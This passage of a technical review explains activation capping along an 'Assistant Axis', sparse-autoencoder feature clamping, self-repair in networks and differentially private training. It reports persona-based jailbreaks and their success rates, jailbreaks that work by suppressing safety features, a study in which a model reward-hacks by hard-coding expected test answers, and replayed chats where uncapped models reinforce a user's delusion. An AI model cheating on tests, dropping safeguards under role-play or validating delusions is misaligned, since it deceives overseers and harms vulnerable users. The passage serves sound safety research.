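A language model first learns to imitate many kinds of speakers from human text. Later training makes one character, the helpful Assistant, its default. Lu and colleagues wanted to know where this character lies among the others in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. (The numbers give each model's size in billions of parameters.)

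With the help of another model, the researchers drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five prompts for each role telling a model to play it. They combined these prompts with 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the speaker views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model picked out the responses that fully adopted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in those responses. They did the same for 1,200 responses in which they gave the model either no role or an instruction to answer as itself.

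The Assistant Axis is the average default vector minus the average role vector, computed separately for each layer. Suppose the default average is (5, 2, 1) and the role average is (2, −2, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection of an activation vector h onto this direction, written ⟨h, v⟩, is the sum of the products of the matching entries of h and v. A higher projection means the activations look more like the Assistant's.

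Two checks suggest that the axis reflects something real about personas. In each model, it was similar to the direction along which the role vectors varied most. Consultants and evaluators lay at one end of that direction and ghosts and bards near the other. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end also changed how the models described themselves. Qwen, in the role of a debugger, normally gave its own name when a user asked for it. After the push, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience.

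### Persona drift

In persona drift, a model moves away from its usual character during a conversation, and its projection on the axis falls. To measure this, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The projection stayed in the Assistant's range when the users wanted help with coding or writing, but fell when they worked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed the model about its own nature.

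Where a reply fell on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on gradual drift. The message's content explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the reply's position, but about 10 percent of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. A request for a checklist tended to bring a model back to the Assistant's range.

To test whether a low projection leads to harm, the researchers had the model play a role in 2,750 opening exchanges and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The projection of the opening reply and the share of harmful answers that followed had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection accounts for roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harm. The angel and demon roles, for instance, are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm,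 which is the best argument for keeping a model there. These results don't show that forcing the projection up would make a demon's answers harmless, so that required a separate test.

### The capping formula

At a capped layer, the software replaces each activation vector h by

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where τ is the threshold. If the projection is at least τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is lower, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ. Despite the name, this cap is a floor. Replacing min with max turns it into an upper limit.

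With v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) again, τ = 2 and h = (3, −1, 4), the projection is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) + 0 × 4 = 1, which is 1 below the threshold. The formula therefore adds 1 × v, and the new vector is (3.6, −0.2, 4). Its projection is 2.16 − 0.16 = 2, which equals the threshold.

Subtracting the projection times v from the vector leaves the part at right angles to v. Before capping, that part is (3, −1, 4) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.4, −1.8, 4). After capping, it is (3.6, −0.2, 4) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which is also (2.4, −1.8, 4). In a model that represents each token with 7,168 numbers, like the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, such a cap would constrain one dimension and leave the other 7,167 unchanged at that layer.

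### Choosing the threshold and the layers

Lu and colleagues set the threshold using projections from 912,000 responses, some in the default persona and others in character. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving abilities.

Anthropic, the AI company where some of the researchers work, describes capping in its summary of the research as a light touch that acts only when activations leave their normal range. The calibration suggests that it acts more often. The threshold is the 25th percentile, which is also roughly the average for default responses. If default responses are spread evenly around that average, close to half of them would fall below the threshold and be adjusted too, though usually by small amounts.

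Capping one layer was not enough to produce a useful effect. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71), each layer with its own direction and threshold. One likely reason a single layer was not enough is that every layer adds its own update to the vector. In the example above, if the next layer added (−0.6, −0.8, 0), the projection would fall from 2 back to 1. Later layers can also partly compensate for an edit, an effect known as self-repair.

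### Effects on jailbreaks and abilities

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model past its safeguards. Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. They measured its abilities on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
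| GSM8k | Math | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

With the best settings, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall benchmark performance. Anthropic reports a reduction of roughly 50 percent. Some settings slightly raised certain scores, but small changes mean little because running the evaluations in different software lowered scores by 2 to 3 percent.

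Many jailbreaks still worked with capping. Without it, they succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time, depending on the model, so a 60 percent reduction would leave a success rate of 26 to 35 percent. The models gave harmful answers to the same kind of question only 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time when no jailbreak was used.

The researchers compared many combinations of layers and thresholds, and chose the best using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks that they report. This tends to make a result look better than it would on new prompts. The effect is probably small, because harmful responses fell by more than 30 percentage points, while the standard error for a rate near 30 percent on 1,100 prompts is about 1.4 points. A more serious limitation is that all the jailbreaks relied on personas, which the axis measures. The results don't show how well capping would work against a jailbreak that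 doesn't change the model's persona.

### Replayed conversations

Lu and colleagues also replayed several conversations with capping turned on, keeping the user's messages the same. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening Qwen's consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With capping, it hedged its claims about consciousness and did not reinforce the delusion.

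In another conversation, a simulated user grew attached to Llama and spoke of leaving the world behind. Without capping, Llama endorsed the idea. With capping, it identified signs of serious emotional distress and suggested connecting with other people. In a third case, a jailbreak prompt assigned Qwen the role of a broker of inside information. The capped model still accepted the role, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

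These replays show how capping can change a reply, but not how often it would help. The researchers ran only a few, and used them to confirm their choice of settings. A real user might also have responded differently to the capped replies, changing the rest of the conversation. Neither capped model used step-by-step reasoning, because Llama 3.3 lacks reasoning training and the researchers turned off Qwen's thinking mode.

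*Where is the Mind?* (2026) repeated part of this work with a conversation from the original study. It capped Qwen's activations only while the model was writing, not while it was processing the user's messages. The model stayed near the Assistant end during its own replies, which the formula guarantees in the capped layers. While it read the user's messages, its position on the axis was largely independent of the persona it adopted in its replies. The paper suggests that the model uses the axis to represent the user during those messages.

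If so, it matters which tokens the cap covers. Lu and colleagues capped activations at every token, including those in the user's messages, so their method may also have altered how the model represented the user. Neither study tested whether this helps or harms.

### Transfer to other languages

The original axis and thresholds came from English text. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis from Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

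| Axis | Cosine similarity to the English axis |
|---|---|
| English, extracted a second time | 0.969 |
| Spanish, the highest | 0.911 |
| Average of 11 languages with the most web text | 0.846 |
| Average of 10 languages with a medium amount | 0.777 |
| Average of 9 languages with the least | 0.577 |
| Swahili, the lowest | 0.378 |

Moving an activation by 1 along the English axis therefore moves it by only 0.378 along the Swahili axis. Random variation explains little of this gap, since two separate extractions of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886. Chinese was an exception to the general pattern, with a similarity of only 0.621 despite its large share of web text. All these figures come from layer 32. The differences between groups of languages were smaller in later layers, where Lu and colleagues applied the cap, but the groups stayed in the same order.

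Yoo and colleagues then projected the average default activation for each language onto the English axis in layers 46 to 53 and compared it with the English threshold. Only English was above the threshold. The other 30 languages were below it, and those with less web text were generally further below. An English cap would therefore change the model's average default state in every other language, even without persona drift.

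These measurements describe geometry. Yoo and colleagues did not run the cap, so its effect on answers in other languages is an inference. Their behavioral evidence comes from steering, which adds a fixed multiple of the direction to every activation. They combined 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages with a jailbreak in which the model plays an amoral chatbot. Without steering, the model gave useful help with 51.1 percent of the requests. Strong steering toward the Assistant reduced this to 22.9 percent, and steering away raised it to 57.7 percent.

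The choice of axis had a much smaller effect. Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering along the English one. With strong steering toward the Assistant, the difference was not statistically significant. An English cap might therefore still reduce harm in Swahili, because it would push nearly everything toward the English Assistant. Its effect on the quality of ordinary Swahili answers is unknown. Yoo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to calibrate thresholds separately for each language.

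### Capping compared with constant steering

Constant steering replaces h with h + s · v, which raises every projection by the same amount s. Suppose three tokens have projections of 3, 1 and −3. A floor of 2 changes them to 3, 2 and 2. Constant steering would need s = 5 to raise the lowest to 2, and would also raise the others to 8 and 6. It also sets no minimum, because the same s would raise a projection of −10 only to −5.

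Lu and colleagues found that steering toward the Assistant also significantly reduced harmful responses to jailbreaks. But Anthropic warns that constant steering could damage a model's abilities, and gives this as the reason for developing the cap.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* compared the two methods on Qwen3.5-27B. The model worked on programming tasks with corrupted tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by hard-coding the expected answers. The researchers found a "hacking" direction by contrasting passages in which the model decided to cheat with passages in which it declined. They then either capped the projection onto this direction or subtracted a constant from it, in a single layer and only on reasoning tokens.

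They also tried a direction found by optimization, which made honest statements more likely and cheating ones less likely. A third direction came from passages in which the model cited written rules against reward hacking. The table's last column shows success on the original tasks, which have correct tests.

| Method | Cheated | Solved original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 27% | 75% |
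| Hacking direction, cap at 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Hacking direction, cap at −12 | 0% | 72% |
| Hacking direction, subtract 6 | 0% | 77% |
| Optimized direction, cap | 0% | 65% |
| Optimized direction, constant addition | 0% | 82% |
| Rule-citing direction, floor | 10% | 73% |
| Rule-citing direction, constant addition | 3% | 72% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 77% |

(Where the researchers tried several strengths, most rows show one of the most effective.)

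Constant steering did about as well as capping here, and better with the rule-citing direction. The expected damage to the model's abilities did not appear. But each figure comes from only 60 runs, so the solve rates have margins of error of around 9 points, and a measured cheating rate of 0 percent is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4 percent. Capping changed the activations less than constant steering did, and the researchers expect this smaller change to reduce unwanted side effects such as incoherent text.

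A single layer was enough in this study but not in the work on personas, so the number of layers needed depends on the model, the direction and the behavior. The hacking direction also captured more than cheating. Moving activations away from it made the model more likely to finish the task and submit its failing solution, because the passages in which the model declined to cheat often came just before it submitted.

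Adding the written rules to the prompt worked almost as well as the best interventions, but one sentence in the user's message telling the model to ignore such rules undid most of the benefit. The researchers did not report the same attack on the capped model.

The researchers also tested the methods on tasks without programming, where the model cheated 42 percent of the time. The activations had a different distribution on these tasks, so the earlier thresholds did not suit them, as had also happened with languages. The researchers chose new thresholds using 91 examples and tested them on another 309. They also retrained the optimized directions. The best cap reduced cheating to 18 percent, and the best constant addition reduced it to 6 percent. However, the share of broken answers rose from 4 percent to 8 percent with that cap and to 11 percent with that addition.

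Activation capping still seems to be a research method. Lu and colleagues call its use in production an open challenge. The public can try it in an online demo, *Assistant Axis* (Lu and colleagues, 2026), which runs an ordinary and a capped version of Llama 3.3 70B side by side.

### What the cap makes certain

The formula guarantees that, apart from rounding errors, the projection is at least τ for every capped token in every capped layer. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds even during a jailbreak. But about ten of Qwen's layers come after the last capped one, and they can lower the projection again before the model outputs a token.

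Even within a capped layer, the guarantee covers the size of the component along v but not its share of the whole vector. In the worked example, the part at right angles to v has length 5, and the capped vector has a cosine similarity of 0.37 to v. If that part were ten times longer, the projection would still be 2, but the cosine similarity would fall to 0.04. The share matters because the layers of these models rescale each vector to a standard size before processing it, so a component that is small relative to the rest has less influence.

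A floor on the cosine similarity itself would limit this effect. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses one to keep a model's writing coherent while researchers steer it. When an activation's similarity to a "coherent English" direction falls below a threshold, the cap raises it. Each layer's threshold lies between the values typical of a model describing a concept in coherent English and those typical of one acting the concept out.

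The reduction in harmful responses holds on average for two models and for jailbreaks like the 1,100 in the test. An attacker would keep trying prompts until one worked, rather than pick them at random from that collection. By the estimate above, at least a quarter of the tested jailbreaks still worked on the capped models. Each of those harmful answers came from a model whose projections were at or above the threshold in every capped layer.

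## Clamping learned features and how networks compensate

Researchers need examples of the behavior they want to control, such as a model playing a role or deciding to cheat, before they can cap activations along a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need these examples to split a model's activations into thousands or millions of features, each with its own direction. Researchers then search for a feature that matches the behavior and clamp it, which means fixing its value while the model runs.

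### Encoding, overwriting and decoding

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations from one layer of a language model. Its encoder computes a value for each feature i from the activation vector x:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

Its decoder then adds up the feature directions dᵢ, weighted by these values, to approximate the original vector:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ.

Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature values,

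‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Because of the penalty, most features are zero on any given token. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time. The largest had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

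To clamp a feature, the software encodes the activations, overwrites the feature's value with a chosen number c, and decodes the result. It can then add the reconstruction error, x − x̂, or leave it out. If it adds the error, everything except the clamped feature cancels:

new x = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) · dᵢ.

Suppose x is (3, −1, 4) and a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is clamped from 1 to 4. The formula adds three times the direction to x, which gives (4.8, 1.4, 4). If the software drops the reconstruction error instead, later layers receive only the reconstruction, which may lack up to 35 percent of the variance. That changes the model's computation on every token, even where the feature already has the clamped value.

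The clamp fixes the number that goes into the decoder, but running the encoder on the edited vector would not necessarily give the same number. The encoder's value for the feature changes by (c − fᵢ) times wᵢ · dᵢ, so if wᵢ · dᵢ is 0.8, the clamp in the example gives a value of 3.4 instead of 4. The values of other features change too, because an SAE has more features than the activations have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular.

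### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known demonstration was in May 2024. Templeton's team had found a feature whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and for 24 hours the public could talk to a version of Claude with this feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model brought up the bridge in most of its replies. When asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and when asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

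The label "Golden Gate Bridge" fits the feature's strongest activations better than its weaker ones, which also occur on text about other landmarks. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, points out that by Anthropic's own ratings, the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues argue that the largest activations matter most because they have the most influence on what the model does. This is a good defense of the label when researchers turn a feature up, but a weaker one when they clamp it to zero, because that also removes the weak activations the label doesn't describe.

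### Amplifying refusal

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether a clamp could make a model safer. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with extensive safety training already in place, and kept the reconstruction error. To find candidate features to clamp, they asked the model for a manual on making Molotov cocktails and listed the features active on at least two tokens of its refusal. Fewer than 100 of the 24,576 features qualified. They then clamped candidates to high values on 250 test prompts and chose the one that increased refusals most consistently.

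The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. The jailbreaks in the second row build up to a harmful request over several messages.

| Measure | No intervention | Safety prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Multi-message jailbreaks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
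| Safe requests refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Math (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The stronger clamp made the model refuse nearly all unsafe requests, but also two-thirds of the safe ones. It also cut the general knowledge score almost to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The lower scores came from wrong answers, since O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the benchmark answers. On MMLU, the clamped model chose option C far more often than any other.

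The safety prompt stopped more jailbreaks than either clamp and barely lowered the benchmark scores. However, it failed on conversations about Molotov cocktails, where jailbreaks succeeded 97 percent of the time with the prompt, 88 percent without it, and 45 percent with the clamp at 12.

Amplifying a feature for Western philosophy could lower accuracy even more than amplifying the refusal feature, and it led the model to claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Clamping a refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B raised refusals of unsafe requests from 60 to 80 percent but lowered the model's MMLU score from 68 to 59 percent. O'Brien and colleagues don't know why amplifying one feature affects so many unrelated tasks. They suggest that a larger SAE might have more precise features.

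### Suppressing hazardous knowledge

Clamping can also be used to suppress a model's use of its knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models with questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they used only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four answer options.

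In one example, the researchers asked the model about antibiotic resistance in bats and clamped a feature for evolution and natural selection wherever it was active. Setting the feature to 0 had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the correct answer, A, with a probability above 99 percent. The probability of A began to fall at clamp values between −10 and −15. By about −20, the model gave answer C with a probability above 99 percent.

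The encoder never produces a negative value, so this clamp moved the feature well outside its natural range. It also seems to have redirected the answer without erasing any knowledge, since a lack of knowledge wouldn't explain why the model gave C such a high probability. Farrell and colleagues note that the knowledge remains in the model's weights.

They also tested whether the feature's own direction mattered by pushing the activations along a randomly chosen feature's direction instead whenever a biology feature was active. This suppressed much less knowledge in the newer Gemma model but worked just as well in the older one. In the older model, the biology features may therefore have served mainly to detect the topic, and any large push may have been enough to disrupt the answer.

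### Unexpected effects on social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured side effects more broadly, using 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. It used constant steering rather than a strict clamp, with strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on general knowledge scores, but the scores fell sharply outside that range.

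Within this range, some features had the effects their labels suggested. Turning up a feature for multiple perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test, and the age bias score fell by 17 percent. Other features had unexpected effects. Raising the strength of a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 percent and the age bias score by 13 percent. The same change to an anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature for concerns about immigration changed them by only 3.9 percent.

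Anthropic explains that a feature's label describes the text on which the feature is active, and that the feature's effect on the output may not match the label. A feature active in discussions of gender bias might make a model less biased, more biased, or just more likely to mention gender. The evaluation covered 29 features out of millions and used multiple-choice questions, so it gives little idea of how common such mismatches are.

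### Safety features that other features suppress

Looking only at active features can miss some that matter for safety. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, point out that about 99 percent of features are inactive on any given prompt, either because the prompt gives them no input or because other active features cancel the input it gives. If a prompt contributes 5 to a feature's input and other features contribute −6, the encoder outputs max(0, −1) = 0, the same as for a feature with no connection to the prompt.

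One study examined five models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, using transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to predict a sublayer's output from its input. In each model, it selected 50 features that were more active on harmful requests the model refused than on harmless ones. For most of these features, setting that feature alone to zero turned a statistically significant share of refusals into compliance, and for one feature the share was 82.5 percent.

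When a jailbreak reworded a request the model had refused, other features suppressed the highest-ranked safety features two to four times as strongly, and the safety features' activation fell by up to 80 percent. Amplifying the suppressing features without changing the prompt also increased harmful compliance, while amplifying random features did not. Swain and Dutta conclude that jailbreaks may work partly by suppressing safety features, not only by activating harmful ones.

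This makes setting a minimum value for a safety feature more attractive, because a clamp overrides the feature's value no matter how strongly other features suppress it. But the Phi-3 Mini results show that keeping a refusal feature high on every prompt can have serious drawbacks.

### The Hydra effect

In Swain and Dutta's tests, removing one feature could change a model's behavior dramatically, but in the bat question it changed nothing. One possible reason is that later layers sometimes make up for the missing feature.

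McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They gave it 1,209 factual-recall prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer, a part of the network that moves information between tokens, with the same layer's output on a different prompt. This removed the layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's preferred next token.

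When a middle layer was removed, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the score that the preferred token lost. For example, if a layer contributed 2 points, removing it would lower the score by about 0.6 points. Some of the compensation came from another attention layer whose contribution grew, which is why the effect is named after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads. The rest came from later sublayers that normally lower the preferred token's score but lowered it less after the removal.

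Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, causes networks to compensate for missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found the same compensation in a model trained without dropout. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would favor networks that can work without them.

### Why compensation happens and how much it varies

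In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied the individual heads that make up an attention layer, using ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3 through self-repair. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the score rose after the removal. For some heads, the size of the contribution did not predict the effect of removing it.

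Part of the repair is a side effect of normalization. Before computing scores, the model divides its final vector by a number S, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so S falls to some smaller S′, and all the remaining contributions grow. The change in a token's score is

(S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · (change in the head's contribution).

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalization makes up for more than half the loss without any other component responding. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30 percent of a head's contribution on average, but they consider this a rough indication because the ratios are so noisy.

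Another cause is that some neurons partly cancel what earlier components add. If a head adds 1 to a score and such a neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. When the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this compensation. In a Llama model with 11,008 neurons per layer, the most important neuron alone made up for at least 10 percent of one head's contribution in over 40 percent of cases. Which neurons matter changes from prompt to prompt, so researchers can't find them once and clamp them as well.

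A more speculative explanation is redundancy. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the first to do it may leave a signal that the task is complete. If researchers remove that head, the signal is missing, so a later head does the task instead. Rushing and Nanda present some evidence for this but note counterexamples, including heads that copy from earlier text and don't seem to have substitutes.

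### Corrections without any removal

Layers also counteract each other without intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The pattern is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

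In many of the main directions that a layer writes, the next layer subtracts about as much as it receives, so if a clamp added 3, almost none of it would remain one layer later. In other directions, the next layer adds about half as much again, so the 3 would become 4.5. The cancellation may be why researchers have had to amplify features to as much as ten times their highest observed value to steer a model effectively. Patrawala and colleagues suggest clamping along directions that the next layer doesn't correct, but they haven't tested the idea.

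Overcoming these corrections can't be the only reason clamps damage a model's abilities. Clamping lowered benchmark scores in both Llama and Phi-3 Mini, but Patrawala and colleagues found no pattern of such corrections in two model families, including Phi.

### Covering more carriers

More than one feature or component may be able to produce a behavior, so clamping one limits the behavior only to the extent that the others don't take over. The self-repair studies measured the scores of single tokens, so their percentages don't apply directly to refusals or harmful answers. Swain and Dutta mention more direct evidence from 2025, in which Prakash and colleagues removed refusal features one after another and uncovered dormant "hydra" features. This compensation happens without any further training.

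An obvious response to this compensation is to clamp more features or more layers. Activation capping covered 8 to 16 layers without an overall loss on benchmarks. However, it changed only activations below a threshold, while O'Brien and colleagues held a feature at a high value throughout. The loss in benchmark performance may therefore depend more on how far and how often a clamp moves the activations than on how many layers it covers.

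The evidence on clamping several features is less encouraging. Farrell and colleagues clamped 10, 20 or 50 biology features at once in the newer Gemma model. This suppressed knowledge on more topics than clamping a single feature could, but clamping 20 or 50 features damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text more than clamping 10 did. Clamping did less damage on web text than an existing method that retrains some of the model's weights, but more on unrelated multiple-choice questions. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude with an open model, reports that steering several Eiffel Tower features together was only marginally better than steering one well-chosen feature, and that the range of strengths that worked was narrow.

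Clamping only when necessary could reduce the side effects. O'Brien and colleagues propose using a separate classifier to decide which prompts need the refusal clamp, so that safe requests would run on the unmodified model. The protection would then depend on the classifier, since any harmful prompt it misjudged as safe would also reach the unmodified model.

Clamping every relevant feature would still leave the reconstruction error unclamped. If the software keeps the error, then with an SAE like those for Claude 3 Sonnet, up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations reaches later layers without going through any feature, and it may carry part of a behavior. Dropping the error would close that path but also remove information the model uses for other tasks.

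## Bounds for privacy, input robustness and hardware faults

Clamping a feature in a language model can fail because the same information may reach the output by another route. Bounds support stronger claims in three other areas. Clipping gradients and adding noise during training limit what a model can reveal about any one training example. A limit on a network's sensitivity guarantees that sufficiently small changes to an image can't change the label the network assigns. Clipping activations to their normal range reduces the damage from hardware errors, although the evidence comes from tests rather than a proof.

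### Differentially private training

Language models can memorize passages from their training data and repeat them word for word, including personal information. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, developed the standard method for neural networks. In each step, the training software does the following:

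1. It draws a random batch, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each example in the batch. The gradient has one entry per model parameter and determines how that example would change the parameters.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, using the formula g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
4. It adds up the gradients, then adds random noise to every entry of the sum. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σC, where σ is a fixed multiplier.
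5. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the parameters.

With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, is clipped to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays the same. Adding or removing one example therefore changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, whatever the example contains. Adding noise in proportion to C makes it hard to tell whether the example was included.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023) points out that each example's gradient must be clipped before averaging. Developers often clip the averaged gradient to keep training stable, but this doesn't limit one example's influence. Suppose 99 gradients have length 1 and another has length 10,000. Their average has a length of about 100 and points in almost exactly the same direction as the large gradient. Shortening the average to length 1 keeps that direction, so a single example still determines the update.

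### What ε and δ promise

The guarantee compares two training sets that differ in one example. For any set S of possible trained models,

P(model is in S, trained with the example) ≤ e^ε · P(model is in S, trained without it) + δ.

The same holds with the two training sets exchanged. Like a quantilizer's limit, the bound caps a probability ratio, in this case between two training runs. For ε = 2, the cap is 7.4, so if a model trained without a certain letter had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a phone number, training on the letter could raise the chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. The δ term allows for rare violations of the ratio cap, and Abadi and colleagues prefer it to be smaller than one divided by the number of examples.

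S could be the set of all models that give a certain answer to a certain prompt, so the guarantee covers every later use of the model. It holds even against an attacker who has the model's parameters and chose all the other training data. Such a strong claim is possible because the examples affect the parameters only through the noisy sums, so the clamp covers the only path. (Choices that developers make by looking at the data, such as how to split text into tokens, are outside the proof.)

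Clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee, because an attacker who knew every other gradient in a batch could subtract them from the sum and recover the last clipped gradient exactly. In the formula, a particular result would have probability 1 with the example and 0 without it. The inequality would then hold only with δ = 1, a value at which it holds for any training method. Noise without clipping also fails, because gradients have no natural maximum length and an unusually long one could stand out above any fixed amount of noise.

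Each training step reveals a little more about the data, so the proof has to add up the privacy loss over all of training. Abadi and colleagues found a tighter bound on this total. In their example, each batch contains 1 percent of the data, σ is 4, δ is 0.00001 and training takes 10,000 steps. The best earlier theorem gives ε = 9.34, and theirs gives 1.26. This lowers the guaranteed cap on the ratio from about 11,000 to 3.5 for the same training.

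### A private language model and its costs

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion parameters. At its release, it was the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Its privacy guarantee has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Private training at this scale requires very large batches. VaultGemma's noise multiplier was 0.61, so the noise across a billion entries had a total length of about 19,000C. Each batch had about 518,000 sequences, whose clipped gradients could add up to at most 518,000C. With a batch of 1,000, they could add up to at most 1,000C, far less than the noise.

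To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and compared its continuations with the next 50 tokens. They detected no memorization, even when they counted near matches. Every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorized a detectable amount.

The table compares VaultGemma with a newer Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

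| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not reported |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may have causes other than private training, since VaultGemma used the data and training recipe of the older Gemma 2. VaultGemma also makes more factual errors than Gemma 3. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factuality scores on science topics of 39.5 percent for VaultGemma and 50.4 percent for Gemma 3.

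The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) lists further drawbacks. Computing a separate gradient for every example takes more time and memory, results depend heavily on the choice of C, and private training can amplify existing biases. This amplification likely happens because unusual examples tend to have large gradients, so clipping removes more of what a model could learn from them.

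The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person or one fact. Training could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate sequence. Applying the definition once per copy multiplies the caps together, so seven copies raise the cap on the ratio from 7.4 to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. The guarantee gives practically no protection to a secret that appears in thousands of documents.

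The guarantee also does not limit the model's general behavior. If a model trained without a certain sequence would write dangerous instructions half the time, a model trained with it would still write them about half the time. Users also have to trust that the developer clipped the gradients and added the noise. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a way to verify this.

### Lipschitz bounds

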